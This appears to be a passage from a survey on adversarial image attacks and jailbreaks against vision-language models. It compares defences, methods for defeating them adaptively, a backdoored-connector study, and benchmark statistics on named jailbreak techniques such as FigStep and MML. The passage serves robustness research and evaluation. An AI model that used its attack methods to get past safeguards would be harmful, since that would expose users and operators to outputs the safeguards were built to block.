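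In the earlier example with pairs of pixels, an attack built for averaging also worked on a pipeline that kept one pixel of each pair. The filter result shows that attacks don't always transfer between pipelines like this. A likely reason is that the attack controlled only what passed through the filter, so removing the filter exposed the network to fine detail that the attack wasn't built to control.

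Addad and colleagues report the same for JPEG, though without figures. Images built with an approximation of JPEG stopped working when the classifier received them uncompressed. However, the approximation was poor, as using it raised the targeted attack's success rate against real JPEG at quality 80 only from 20.4% to 20.5%. The filter experiment is therefore better evidence that wrongly assuming a defence can make an attack fail.

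When the researchers optimised each image for both cases at once, the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time without the filter and 98.4% with it. An attacker who is unsure whether a pipeline includes a particular step can therefore prepare for both possibilities with almost no loss in success rate. A tester who reuses stored attack images, however, may find a new pipeline robust only because the images were built for an old one.

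### The same operations on vision-language models

*Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives the clearest recent comparison of separate transformations. It measures each one twice, first against images optimised without it and then against images optimised through it. The paper tests models whose connector an attacker has secretly tampered with, so its success rates don't apply to an untouched model.

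| Transformation | Success when the attack ignores it | Success when the attack accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, all qualities tested | 0% | 82.5–93.0% |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 1.0 | 0% | 97.5% |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| Rounding to 5 bits | 82.0% | 98.8% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 0% | 99.0% |

The right-hand column shows that rounding and blur offer almost no protection against an informed attacker, and JPEG only a little, although JPEG, blur and 4-bit rounding look like perfect defences in the middle column. The jump between 5 and 4 bits is probably due to the spacing of the brightness levels, which are about 8 apart at 5 bits and 17 apart at 4, so coarser rounding erases larger changes.

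JPEG worked better as a defence in *DRIFT* (2026), which uses an adversarial patch in the scene to attack models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. At JPEG qualities of 75 and above, the attack still succeeded 75–100% of the time on two groups of tasks and 38–94% on a third. Below a quality of about 50 to 60, it succeeded 0–12% of the time on these three groups. On a fourth group, its success rate never fell below 16%, even at quality 10. When the researchers optimised the patch through JPEG at quality 50, its success rate rose from 2% to 28.7%.

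Informed attackers therefore recovered most of their success against JPEG in one study and less than a third in the other. The studies used different models, attacks and kinds of perturbation, so the results don't show which of these matters.

Commercial models have also remained vulnerable despite such transformations. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports targeted attacks on six of them, with 100 pairs of images per model. After JPEG compression at quality 75, the paper's new attack succeeded 80.3% of the time on average, and the earlier MPCAttack succeeded 64.0% of the time. After rounding pixel values to 4 bits, the rates were 77.8% and 60.5%. In the connector study, the same rounding stopped every attack when the attacker did not account for it.

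Attacks designed to transfer may be more robust because they already have to work across different models. The other four defences in the test, which include median filtering and two learned methods of cleaning images, were stronger. The published averages imply that the new attack had a success rate of about 64% across those four. All these figures are means over six products, so results for individual products could differ as much as those for GPT-4o and Claude did in the earlier transfer studies.

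One simple transformation, adding random noise to the image, has held up in a test against an attacker who knew about it. Malik and colleagues added the noise to each image before it reached LLaVA with its ordinary CLIP encoder. The attacker didn't know the exact noise values and averaged the loss over several noisy copies of the image. The noise still raised scores under attack from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, and it barely changed scores on clean images.

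The researchers' explanation is that an attacked image sits in an unstable position. After the connector, the vectors for clean and attacked images had a cosine similarity of 0.53. Adding noise to the attacked image raised it to 0.71. In a model with a robust encoder and adversarial training, the similarity was about 0.95 with or without noise.

This result is hard to reconcile with the defeat of random resizing in 2018. Noise may be a better defence for these models, but the attack may also have averaged over too few copies, as the attack by Xie et al. did. Malik and colleagues could test this by increasing the number of copies until the score stopped falling.

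### Moving a robust encoder between models

Adversarial fine-tuning takes a trained CLIP encoder and continues training it on attacked images. TeCoA, from 2023, trains the encoder to match attacked ImageNet pictures to the names of their classes. Schlarmann et al. dropped the class names in *Robust CLIP* (2024), whose encoder is known as FARE. For each image x, it minimises

max over δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖², subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

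φ₀ is the original CLIP encoder and φ is the encoder being trained. φ should give the attacked picture nearly the same vector that φ₀ gives the clean picture.

This objective lets a developer replace CLIP with FARE in any model built on the same version of CLIP and leave the rest unchanged. The model's connector was trained on CLIP's vectors and depends on their meanings, which FARE largely preserves. Malik and colleagues argue that staying so close to CLIP also limits how robust the encoder can become.

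They gave every encoder the full LLaVA training procedure, including a new connector, so their results compare the encoders under equal conditions and don't measure the effect of swapping an encoder without retraining. The table shows their averages over two caption sets and four question sets, with the multi-stage attack at 8/255. The last column is the score on clean TextVQA, the reading test.

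| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked | TextVQA, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0 | 42.9 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 | 31.0 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 | 24.9 |
| AdvXL-H | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 21.0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 | 39.0 |

Defences lose different amounts of clean accuracy on different tasks. FARE loses nothing on VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by blind people, but loses more than a quarter of its score on TextVQA, where AdvXL-H loses half. An average over all tasks would understate the loss for a developer whose product reads documents.

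Robust encoders don't always score lower than CLIP on clean images. AdvXLCLIP-H, the larger version of the last encoder in the table, scored 122.7 on clean COCO captions and 42.3 on TextVQA, about the same as CLIP. But it is also larger than the CLIP encoder in this comparison. An ordinary CLIP of the same size might have scored higher, so robustness may still reduce clean performance.

A robust encoder's protection also depends on the perturbation budget it was trained for. Malik and colleagues trained FARE with a budget of up to 4/255. When they ran 10,000 attack steps to force a particular caption, the FARE model partly resisted at 4/255, but the attack mostly succeeded at 8/255.

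The FARE and Sim-CLIP encoders were fine-tuned on 224-pixel images, but LLaVA-1.5 uses a version of CLIP that takes 336-pixel images. Malik and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning at the larger size rather than assume that robustness would carry over, and they warn that the change in size may make their results differ from the published ones.

The fine-tuned encoders differ little from one another compared with these effects. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* presents a newer encoder, DAFT, and tests it in LLaVA at 8/255. DAFT's average caption score was 8.0 points higher than TeCoA's and 1.8 higher than FARE's. On questions, it led TeCoA by 0.6 points and FARE by 1.4. FARE therefore beats TeCoA by about 6 points on captions but trails it by about 1 on questions, so which of the two is more robust depends on the task.

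The training data seems to matter more than the loss function. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on attacked web images with their captions and found it more robust than CLIP models trained with earlier methods. Applying a similar loss to ImageNet pictures and class names brought no benefit. Web images differ from ImageNet in more than their captions, so the captions may not be the cause. Still, the result fits the finding that encoders trained on attacked web images do best in LLaVA.

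The new method had an advantage on two CLIP encoders, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, which are the same size but split images into patches of different sizes. On ViT-B/16, its accuracy averaged over 14 classification datasets was 56.1% on clean images and 33.6% under AutoAttack. But the attack budget was only 1/255, and the test did not include a language model.

Researchers disagree about whether to keep training the encoder when they train the rest of the model on attacked images. Wang and colleagues kept training it, at a twentieth of the normal learning rate. Malik and colleagues found that updating the encoder at this stage lowered the average caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, and they advise keeping it fixed. Wang and colleagues may have avoided most of this loss because their learning rate was so low.

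None of this gives a developer a ready-made encoder for a newer model. FARE is trained to match one version of CLIP, whereas Qwen3-VL uses several layers of an encoder derived from SigLIP-2. To adapt the defence to Qwen3-VL, the developer would have to repeat the adversarial fine-tuning on that encoder and preserve the features at each of those layers.

### Rewording the prompt

In 2024, Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried a defence that needs almost no extra computation. They changed only the prompt, keeping the same model and attacked images. For captioning, the original prompt asked for a short caption. Some new versions began with a warning that the image was, or might be, adversarially perturbed. Others added an irrelevant sentence or a string of random characters.

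The table shows COCO scores under Auto-PGD at 8/255, and the share of the clean score that each model kept with the same prompt.

| Added to the prompt | 7B, clean | 7B, attacked | Share kept | 13B, clean | 13B, attacked | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 119.0 | 12.5 | 11% | 123.7 | 7.0 | 6% |
| Random characters | 120.9 | 94.6 | 78% | 120.5 | 111.7 | 93% |
| Irrelevant sentence | 108.0 | 88.5 | 82% | 120.7 | 111.1 | 92% |
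| "Could be" perturbed | 112.8 | 91.5 | 81% | 125.3 | 113.5 | 91% |
| "Being" perturbed | 64.1 | 54.1 | 84% | 122.1 | 114.7 | 94% |

The content of the added text seems to make little difference. Relative to the smaller model's score on clean images, all four additions work about equally well, and random characters help as much as a warning. Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that mentioning a possible attack helps much more than stating that one has happened. Under attack, the smaller model does score 91.5 with the first wording and 54.1 with the second, but the second also nearly halves its score on clean images.

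Rephrasing also helped with questions. On VQAv2, it raised the smaller model's score from 26.7 to 48.8 and the larger model's from 33.6 to 54.8. The researchers also tested warnings, but they gave them to a separate language model that rewrote the questions. They told this model that the image would or could be perturbed and asked it for a longer question with the same meaning. They did not ask it to include a warning in the question, so the scores from these warning tests are best read as further tests of rephrasing.

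How to interpret the results depends on whether the researchers rebuilt the attack for each new prompt, which the paper does not state explicitly. It mentions no new optimisation, and its captions describe giving the perturbed images to the model with different prompts, which suggests that the researchers reused the same images throughout.

The scores also suggest that the attack images were optimised for the original prompt, not the one with the definite warning. With the original prompt, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 106.4 under the single-step FGSM attack and 7.0 under Auto-PGD. With the definite warning, it scored 113.8 and 114.7. If Auto-PGD had been run against the new prompt, it would almost certainly have lowered the score far more than FGSM did.

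If so, the experiment measures transfer from one prompt to another on the same model. It shows that the images had been fitted closely to the exact wording, much as the images of Addad and colleagues had been fitted to a filter, but it doesn't show that the reworded prompt resists attack. An attacker who knew the new wording could optimise for it, and one who didn't could average over many wordings, as Athalye and colleagues averaged over random crops. Schaeffer and colleagues easily built images that worked on the attacked model with many different harmful requests, so an attack doesn't have to depend on one text.

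The result matters for some real attacks, because someone who posts an altered photograph online can't know what a user will later ask about it. Scores measured with the exact prompt used to build the attack therefore overstate the danger from such an attacker. This doesn't apply to attacks computed on the vision encoder alone, such as M-Attack, because they never use a prompt.

The recovery also complicates Bhagwatkar and colleagues' explanation for their other results, that the attack corrupts the image vectors before they reach the language model. Rewording the prompt brought the larger model's captions back to over 90% of their clean score, so the vectors must have kept most of the picture's content. These attacks must therefore have worked partly through how the language model handled that content under one particular prompt.

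### Attacking the whole pipeline

An adaptive evaluation starts once the defence is complete, because any later change to the defence requires a new attack. The attacker perturbs the submitted file and treats every later step as part of the target, including resizing, compression, the codebook lookup in a model such as Chameleon, and the prompt template. The attacker replaces steps that have no usable gradient with smooth substitutes and averages over many draws of any random steps.

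Athalye and colleagues stress that the substitute should replace a step only when the attack computes the gradient. When they also used it to compute the output, their attacks became many times weaker or useless. Something similar happened later with the direct stand-in for Chameleon's tokeniser. The final score should come from a saved file that passes through the unmodified pipeline. Addad and colleagues did this in 2018 by saving their images as PNG files and reloading them.

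A low success rate can still mean that the attack was poor. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- Images built on another model do better than a white-box attack.
- Random search finds adversarial images where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't increase success.
- With no limit on the perturbation, the attack still fails on some images.

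Several results for vision-language models show these signs. The 336-pixel CLIP model of Bhagwatkar and colleagues sometimes scored higher at larger perturbation budgets. Q-MLLM, with its added image codes, resisted every harmful request even when the perturbation was unlimited. This is less conclusive for a jailbreak than for a classifier, because an image that makes the model comply may not exist for every request. But since Q-MLLM also blocks the gradient, there is strong reason to repeat the test.

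When a defence is tested against several attacks, Athalye and colleagues recommend counting the best attack for each image before averaging. If two attacks fool a model on opposite halves of the images, each leaves 50% accuracy when reported separately, but an attacker who can run both fools the model on every image.

### The value of raising an attacker's cost

*DRIFT* argues that JPEG compression is a useful defence even though it is imperfect. An attack that allowed for the compression succeeded 28.7% of the time, and the paper describes it as still much weaker than an attack with no defence in place. Compression also needs no training. Das and colleagues also say their method is fast enough for real-time use, where slower ways of cleaning an image would be impractical.

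Athalye and colleagues argue that a model isn't more robust than another just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. They say a threat model shouldn't artificially limit the attacker's computing power, for example to fewer than several thousand steps.

The objection is stronger in some cases than in others. In the connector study, attack success rose from 0% to 99% once the attack accounted for 4-bit rounding, so the defence only made the attacker do some extra work. In *DRIFT*, the attack remained weaker even after the extra work. If no better attack can close that gap, JPEG limits what the attacker can achieve rather than just causing a delay. *DRIFT* describes its test as a first probe, so the 28.7% may well rise.

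Keeping parts of a defence secret can also make attacks harder. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may hide some details, and they note that Guo and colleagues' method of rebuilding pictures from clean patches may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it works. Uncertainty about a single filter hardly hindered Addad and colleagues' attack. But against a vote among five classifiers, their targeted attack succeeded 78.9% of the time without filters and only 43.1% with them. They ran only 20 steps, so the weakness of the attack may explain part of that drop.

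Later attackers may also not need to repeat the work of defeating a defence. Athalye and colleagues published code for each of their attacks, which anyone could use as a starting point.

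## How far a result from a few models generalises

Researchers tested most of the attacks and defences described so far on a few models, and some on only one. Anyone who applies such a result to another model is treating the tested models as a sample. The uncertainty comes from both the choice of images or prompts and the choice of models, and testing more images or prompts reduces only the uncertainty from the first source.

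### More images do not replace more models

If an attack succeeds on 80% of 1,000 images against one model, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/1000), or about 1.3 percentage points, so the attack's true success rate against that model on similar images is probably between 77% and 83%. The tester can't use this range to predict the rate for another model, because testing one model gives no information about how much models differ.

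Suppose that success rates vary between models with a standard deviation of 30 points. This is plausible, since text suffixes built on pairs of vision-language models succeeded between 0 and 100% of the time on other models. If the tester takes the 80% as an estimate for models in general, this variation combines with the 1.3-point sampling error to give a total error of √(30² + 1.3²), or 30.03 points. The number of images barely changes this total, which would be 30.3 points with 100 images and 30.0 with 10,000.

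Published confidence intervals often cover only the error from using a limited number of prompts. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports 95% intervals for seven language models, based on 250 prompts per model, and finds that 14 of the 21 pairs of models differ significantly. More prompts would probably show significant differences between more pairs, but they wouldn't narrow the range of results to expect from an eighth model.

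### The average and the next model

Testing several models gives an estimate of s, the standard deviation of results between models. With m independent models, the standard error of their average is s/√m, while the standard error in predicting one new model's result is s√(1 + 1/m). For ten models and an s of 30 points, these are 9.5 and 31.5 points. Testing more models shrinks the error of the average towards zero, but the prediction error stays above 30 points because individual models still vary around the average.

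The largest recent comparison of vision-language models shows a spread of this order. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, collected 16,320 responses from each of 16 models. They combined 272 harmful requests with six ways of framing the request, five kinds of accompanying image, and instructions given either as text or inside a picture. These are jailbreaks that rely on wording and visible content, without optimised perturbations. Average success ranged from 2.17% on GPT-5 to 78.38% on GLM-4.6V. (GPT-5 was also the judge, so it graded its own replies.)

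The 16 averages have a mean of 45% and a standard deviation of about 22 points. Sampling error within each model is much smaller, only about 3 points even if all 60 versions of a request always had the same outcome. If the models were a random sample from a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a 95% interval for the average over all such models would run from 34% to 57%, and the interval for one new model would run from 0 to about 93%.

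Some measurements vary much less. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) tests a detector that identifies jailbreaks from changes in a language model's uncertainty between layers. Its score, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.798 on a Llama model, 0.752 on Qwen3 and 0.796 on Gemma. The paper calls the standard deviation of 0.021 remarkably low, but the usual estimate for a sample, which divides by one less than the number of models, is 0.026. With only three models, a 95% prediction interval for the score on a fourth would still run from about 0.65 to 0.91.

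### Models that share an encoder

These formulas assume that the models are independent, but models that share a vision encoder are not, at least under attacks that work by corrupting the encoder's output. If the encoder is fragile, all of them will tend to do badly, so some of what the tester learns from the second model is already known from the first.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the correlation between the success rates of two models with the same encoder is 0.6. Then differences between encoders account for 540 of the total variance of 900 (30²), and everything else accounts for the other 360. Testing ten models with the same encoder reduces only the second part. The variance of their average is 540 + 360/10 = 576, so the standard error is 24 points, compared with 9.5 for ten independent models.

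The general formula for the effective number of models is m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation. Here it gives 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6. Adding further models with the same encoder can never raise it above 1/0.6, or 1.7. Spreading the same ten tests over more encoders helps far more:

| Ten models tested | Standard error of the average | Effective number of models |
|---|---|---|
| All with one encoder | 24.0 points | 1.6 |
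| Two encoders, five models each | 17.5 points | 2.9 |
| Five encoders, two models each | 12.0 points | 6.3 |
| Ten encoders | 9.5 points | 10 |

A tester who uses only one encoder is also likely to underestimate how uncertain the average result is. The ten results would typically have a standard deviation of only 19 points, because this leaves out the variation between encoders. Dividing by √10 gives an apparent standard error of 6 points, a quarter of the true one.

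The value of ρ depends on the attack. It may be high for attacks that make a model misread an image, since changing only the encoder's training moved LLaVA's caption scores under attack by 75 points. For image jailbreaks, sharing an encoder was not enough to make attacks transfer between models, so the language model and its safety training probably matter more.

No one has measured ρ for a large set of vision-language models, but there is a good measurement for small language models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 models with a billion parameters each. The models came from 25 collections of training text, with three base models per collection, each trained from a different random seed. The researchers gave two copies of each base model the same safety training, but with the examples in a different order.

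The training text accounted for 49% of the variance in how often jailbreaks succeeded against a model, the base model for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for 19%. Averaging the six models trained on one collection of text leaves all of the variance from the text, a third of that from the base model and a sixth of that from the order, or 63% of the total. The six models therefore give about as much information as 1.6 independent models, and all 150 give about as much as 40. These figures are rough because the 95% interval for the training text's share runs from 12% to 70%.

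Chang and colleagues found a different pattern when they looked at which prompts broke each model. Success rates on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.984 between models with the same base model, 0.811 between models trained on the same text from different seeds, and 0.779 between models with different training text. Two training runs on the same data therefore agreed only slightly more than runs on different data. Replacing the safety data with other public data left the gap between the first two correlations almost unchanged in the three base models they retrained.

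The difference matters most to a tester who reports the best attack. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the one that worked best on one model was also the best on a model from another seed in 27% of pairs, compared with 67% of pairs that shared a base model. Average strength transferred better, as the tenth of the prompts that most often broke one model broke a model from another seed only about 7% less often. A set of strong attacks may therefore remain useful on a new model even if their ranking changes.

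The models in this experiment were small and took only text as input. Still, many developers of adapter-based models start from the same few published language models, so their models may be more like the pairs that shared a base model than like models trained separately.

A family name is only a rough guide to which models are related. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues found in *HarmBench* (2024) that attack success rates were very stable within six families of language models, across sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but varied widely between families. In *MMJailBench*, by contrast, Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 59%, Qwen3-VL 8B 20% and Qwen3-VL-Plus 62%. Five of the 16 models in that benchmark are from the Qwen and GLM families. Counting each family once changes the average only from 45% to 42%, but the same imbalance could matter a great deal in a smaller benchmark.

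### Whether the strongest attack stays the strongest

Attacks might rank in the same order across models even if their success rates differ. Mazeika and colleagues were the first to test this on a large scale, with 18 attack methods and 33 language models. Each attack had a low success rate on at least one model, but all the models were vulnerable to at least one attack.

Earlier benchmarks for vision-language models covered few models, between 5 and 12 each in the five that *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) lists. The paper's abstract gives 18 models, but its main comparison covers ten. Jia, Liao and colleagues tested eight black-box jailbreaks on those ten, and the table shows success rates for five of these attacks. FigStep puts the request into the picture as text, MML encodes the request, CS-DJ surrounds it with distracting images, HIMRD divides it between image and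 text, and JOOD alters the inputs so that they look unlike the safety training data.

| Model | FigStep | MML | CS-DJ | HIMRD | JOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.2% | 15.3% | 9.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.8% | 50.7% | 32.0% | 30.6% | 21.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.2% | 7.5% | 14.3% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 13.9% | 52.2% | 23.4% | 17.4% | 9.7% |
| Doubao-Seed | 24.3% | 28.3% | 47.5% | 33.1% | 30.2% |
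| Qwen3-VL 30B | 30.9% | 34.6% | 38.1% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28.3% | 54.7% | 21.6% | 44.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 44.5% | 0.3% | 25.6% | 24.5% | 15.9% |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 51.3% | 22.7% | 30.9% | 43.1% | 38.2% |
| Kimi-VL | 39.9% | 10.3% | 39.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |

Of these five attacks, MML is the strongest on four models, and CS-DJ and FigStep are each the strongest on three. Averaged over all pairs of models, the rank correlation is only 0.06, where 1 means that two models put the attacks in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. This average was calculated from the table, because Jia and colleagues don't report a measure of agreement.

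Averaged over the ten models, CS-DJ leads FigStep by 2.5 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 4.5 points, so the average doesn't reliably show which ranks higher either.

In the same table, the rankings of the ten models under two different attacks have a correlation of about 0.4 on average, largely because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 resist most attacks. Testing with one attack therefore shows more about how models compare than testing one model shows about how attacks compare.

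MML probably failed on DeepSeek-VL2 because the model couldn't decode the request, so the failure may have little to do with safety. Jia and colleagues also rated from 1 to 5 how closely each reply matched the request. DeepSeek-VL2's replies to MML averaged 1.2, while those of Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted nearly all the attempts, averaged 2.3. If decoding was the obstacle, a more capable successor to DeepSeek-VL2 could be more vulnerable to MML.

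In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared a larger set of attacks, on image classifiers. They reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and ran them under the same settings, with 1,000 images and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The targets were four convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. Most of the attacks used a single surrogate, the convolutional network ResNet-50, so their ranking might change with a different surrogate.

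Ranking two attacks by their success on the surrogate model can give the wrong order for every other target. On the surrogate, ResNet-50, an iterated version of FGSM succeeds on 99.6% of images, compared with 49.2% for the one-step version. On all 12 other targets the one-step version does better, for example by 54.6% to 36.5% on the classifier VGG-16.

Results on ordinary classifiers don't predict results on defended ones. TIM, an attack that shifts the image, is weaker than DIM, which resizes and pads it, on all eight ordinary classifiers. But against DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a generative model, TIM succeeds 32.3% of the time and DIM 19.9%.

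The ranking of attacks also depends on the attacker's goal. OPS averages the attack over many altered images and slightly altered surrogate models, while L2T learns how to alter the image. OPS has the higher success rate when any wrong label counts (91.2% against 76.4%), but L2T has the higher rate when the classifier must give a label the attacker chose (56.6% against 37.7%).

Several newer attacks were weaker than an older one, VMI-FGSM. Wang, Ge and colleagues take this as a sign that the original papers made unfair comparisons.

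### Whether the best defence stays the best

There is less evidence on defences. Jia and colleagues tested each defence on only one model. They used GPT-4o for the 13 defences that filter inputs or outputs, and LLaVA-1.5 for the two that change the model itself. Their results therefore can't show whether a defence's rank holds on another model.

Even on a single model, GPT-4o, which defence works better depends on the attack. The JailGuard filter cuts the success rate of the CS-DJ attack from 23.0% to 3.1%, but only lowers MML's from 56.6% to 56.1%. Another filter, QGuard, cuts MML's success rate to 0.1% but CS-DJ's only to 18.7%. On LLaVA-1.5, both attacks succeed less than 1% of the time without any defence, so that model can't be used to test whether a defence stops them.

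In the review of image classifiers, HGD, which uses a trained network to remove perturbations, is the best of the five defences against iterated FGSM, which fools it 5.9% of the time. It is the worst against MEF, the strongest of the gradient-based attacks, which fools it 86.7% of the time. For the adversarially trained classifier, the success rate rises much less, from 39.7% to 47.6%. Much of that classifier's error is probably not due to the attacks, because the success rate counts every wrong label and the classifier may mislabel many clean images too. Without each model's clean error rate, a reader could mistake lower accuracy on clean images for weaker protection.

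Mazeika and colleagues adversarially trained only one base model, Mistral 7B, using prompts built with GCG, a text attack. GCG then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B, but the training helped less against other kinds of attack.

### What a report has to record

Some apparent differences between models come from the test itself. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three language models and scored the results in three ways. Translating requests into rarely used languages had the highest success rate of the eight, 96.0%, when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but the lowest, 2.7%, when a language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. Many of the replies only translated the request back into English.

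The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking of attacks. On the language model Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request led one that wraps it in a story by 32 points. When Nguyen and colleagues limited both to five responses per request, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points, though the limit also reduced its number of separate searches. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts (1 − 0.99^90).

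A reader can therefore interpret a robustness result, and compare it with another, only if the report gives the following details:

- The exact version of the model, with its encoder and language model, or the date of the test for a commercial product. Two training runs on the same data can have different weaknesses. Wang, Ge and colleagues also note that a popular software library now supplies more robust weights for its ResNet classifiers, so the name ResNet-50 alone no longer identifies the target.
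- The resizing library, its version, the filter and whether it applies antialiasing.
- The size of the submitted image, the size that reached the encoder, the number of tiles, and any pixel cap or detail setting.
- The point in the pipeline where the researcher added the perturbation, and whether the budget is in pixel values or normalised units.
- The file format. Many researchers test images as floating-point numbers, which can hold changes smaller than one brightness level. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend saving the images as PNG or JPEG before testing them. For JPEG, the report also needs the quality setting.
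- The text tokeniser, the chat template and the full wording of the prompt, since rewording alone restored most of one attacked model's caption score.
- The numerical precision of the attack and of the target, since the multi-stage attack on LLaVA used higher precision for its hardest cases.
- The sampling temperature, the number of attempts and the maximum length of a reply. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues found that length alone could change success rates by up to 30% when the scoring only looked for refusal phrases.
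- The judge, its version and threshold, and the score without an attack. Mazeika and colleagues warn that a closed model used as a judge can change without notice.
- The results for each model separately, including the models on which the attack failed.

Reporting results for each model matters because an average can be far from every model's result. The 45% average success rate in *MMJailBench* is 43 points above GPT-5's rate and 33 below GLM-4.6V's. Success rates for the same altered photographs differed by up to 65 points between GPT-4o and Claude. If researchers also publish the outcome for each image or prompt, others can estimate the correlation between models instead of assuming a value such as 0.6.
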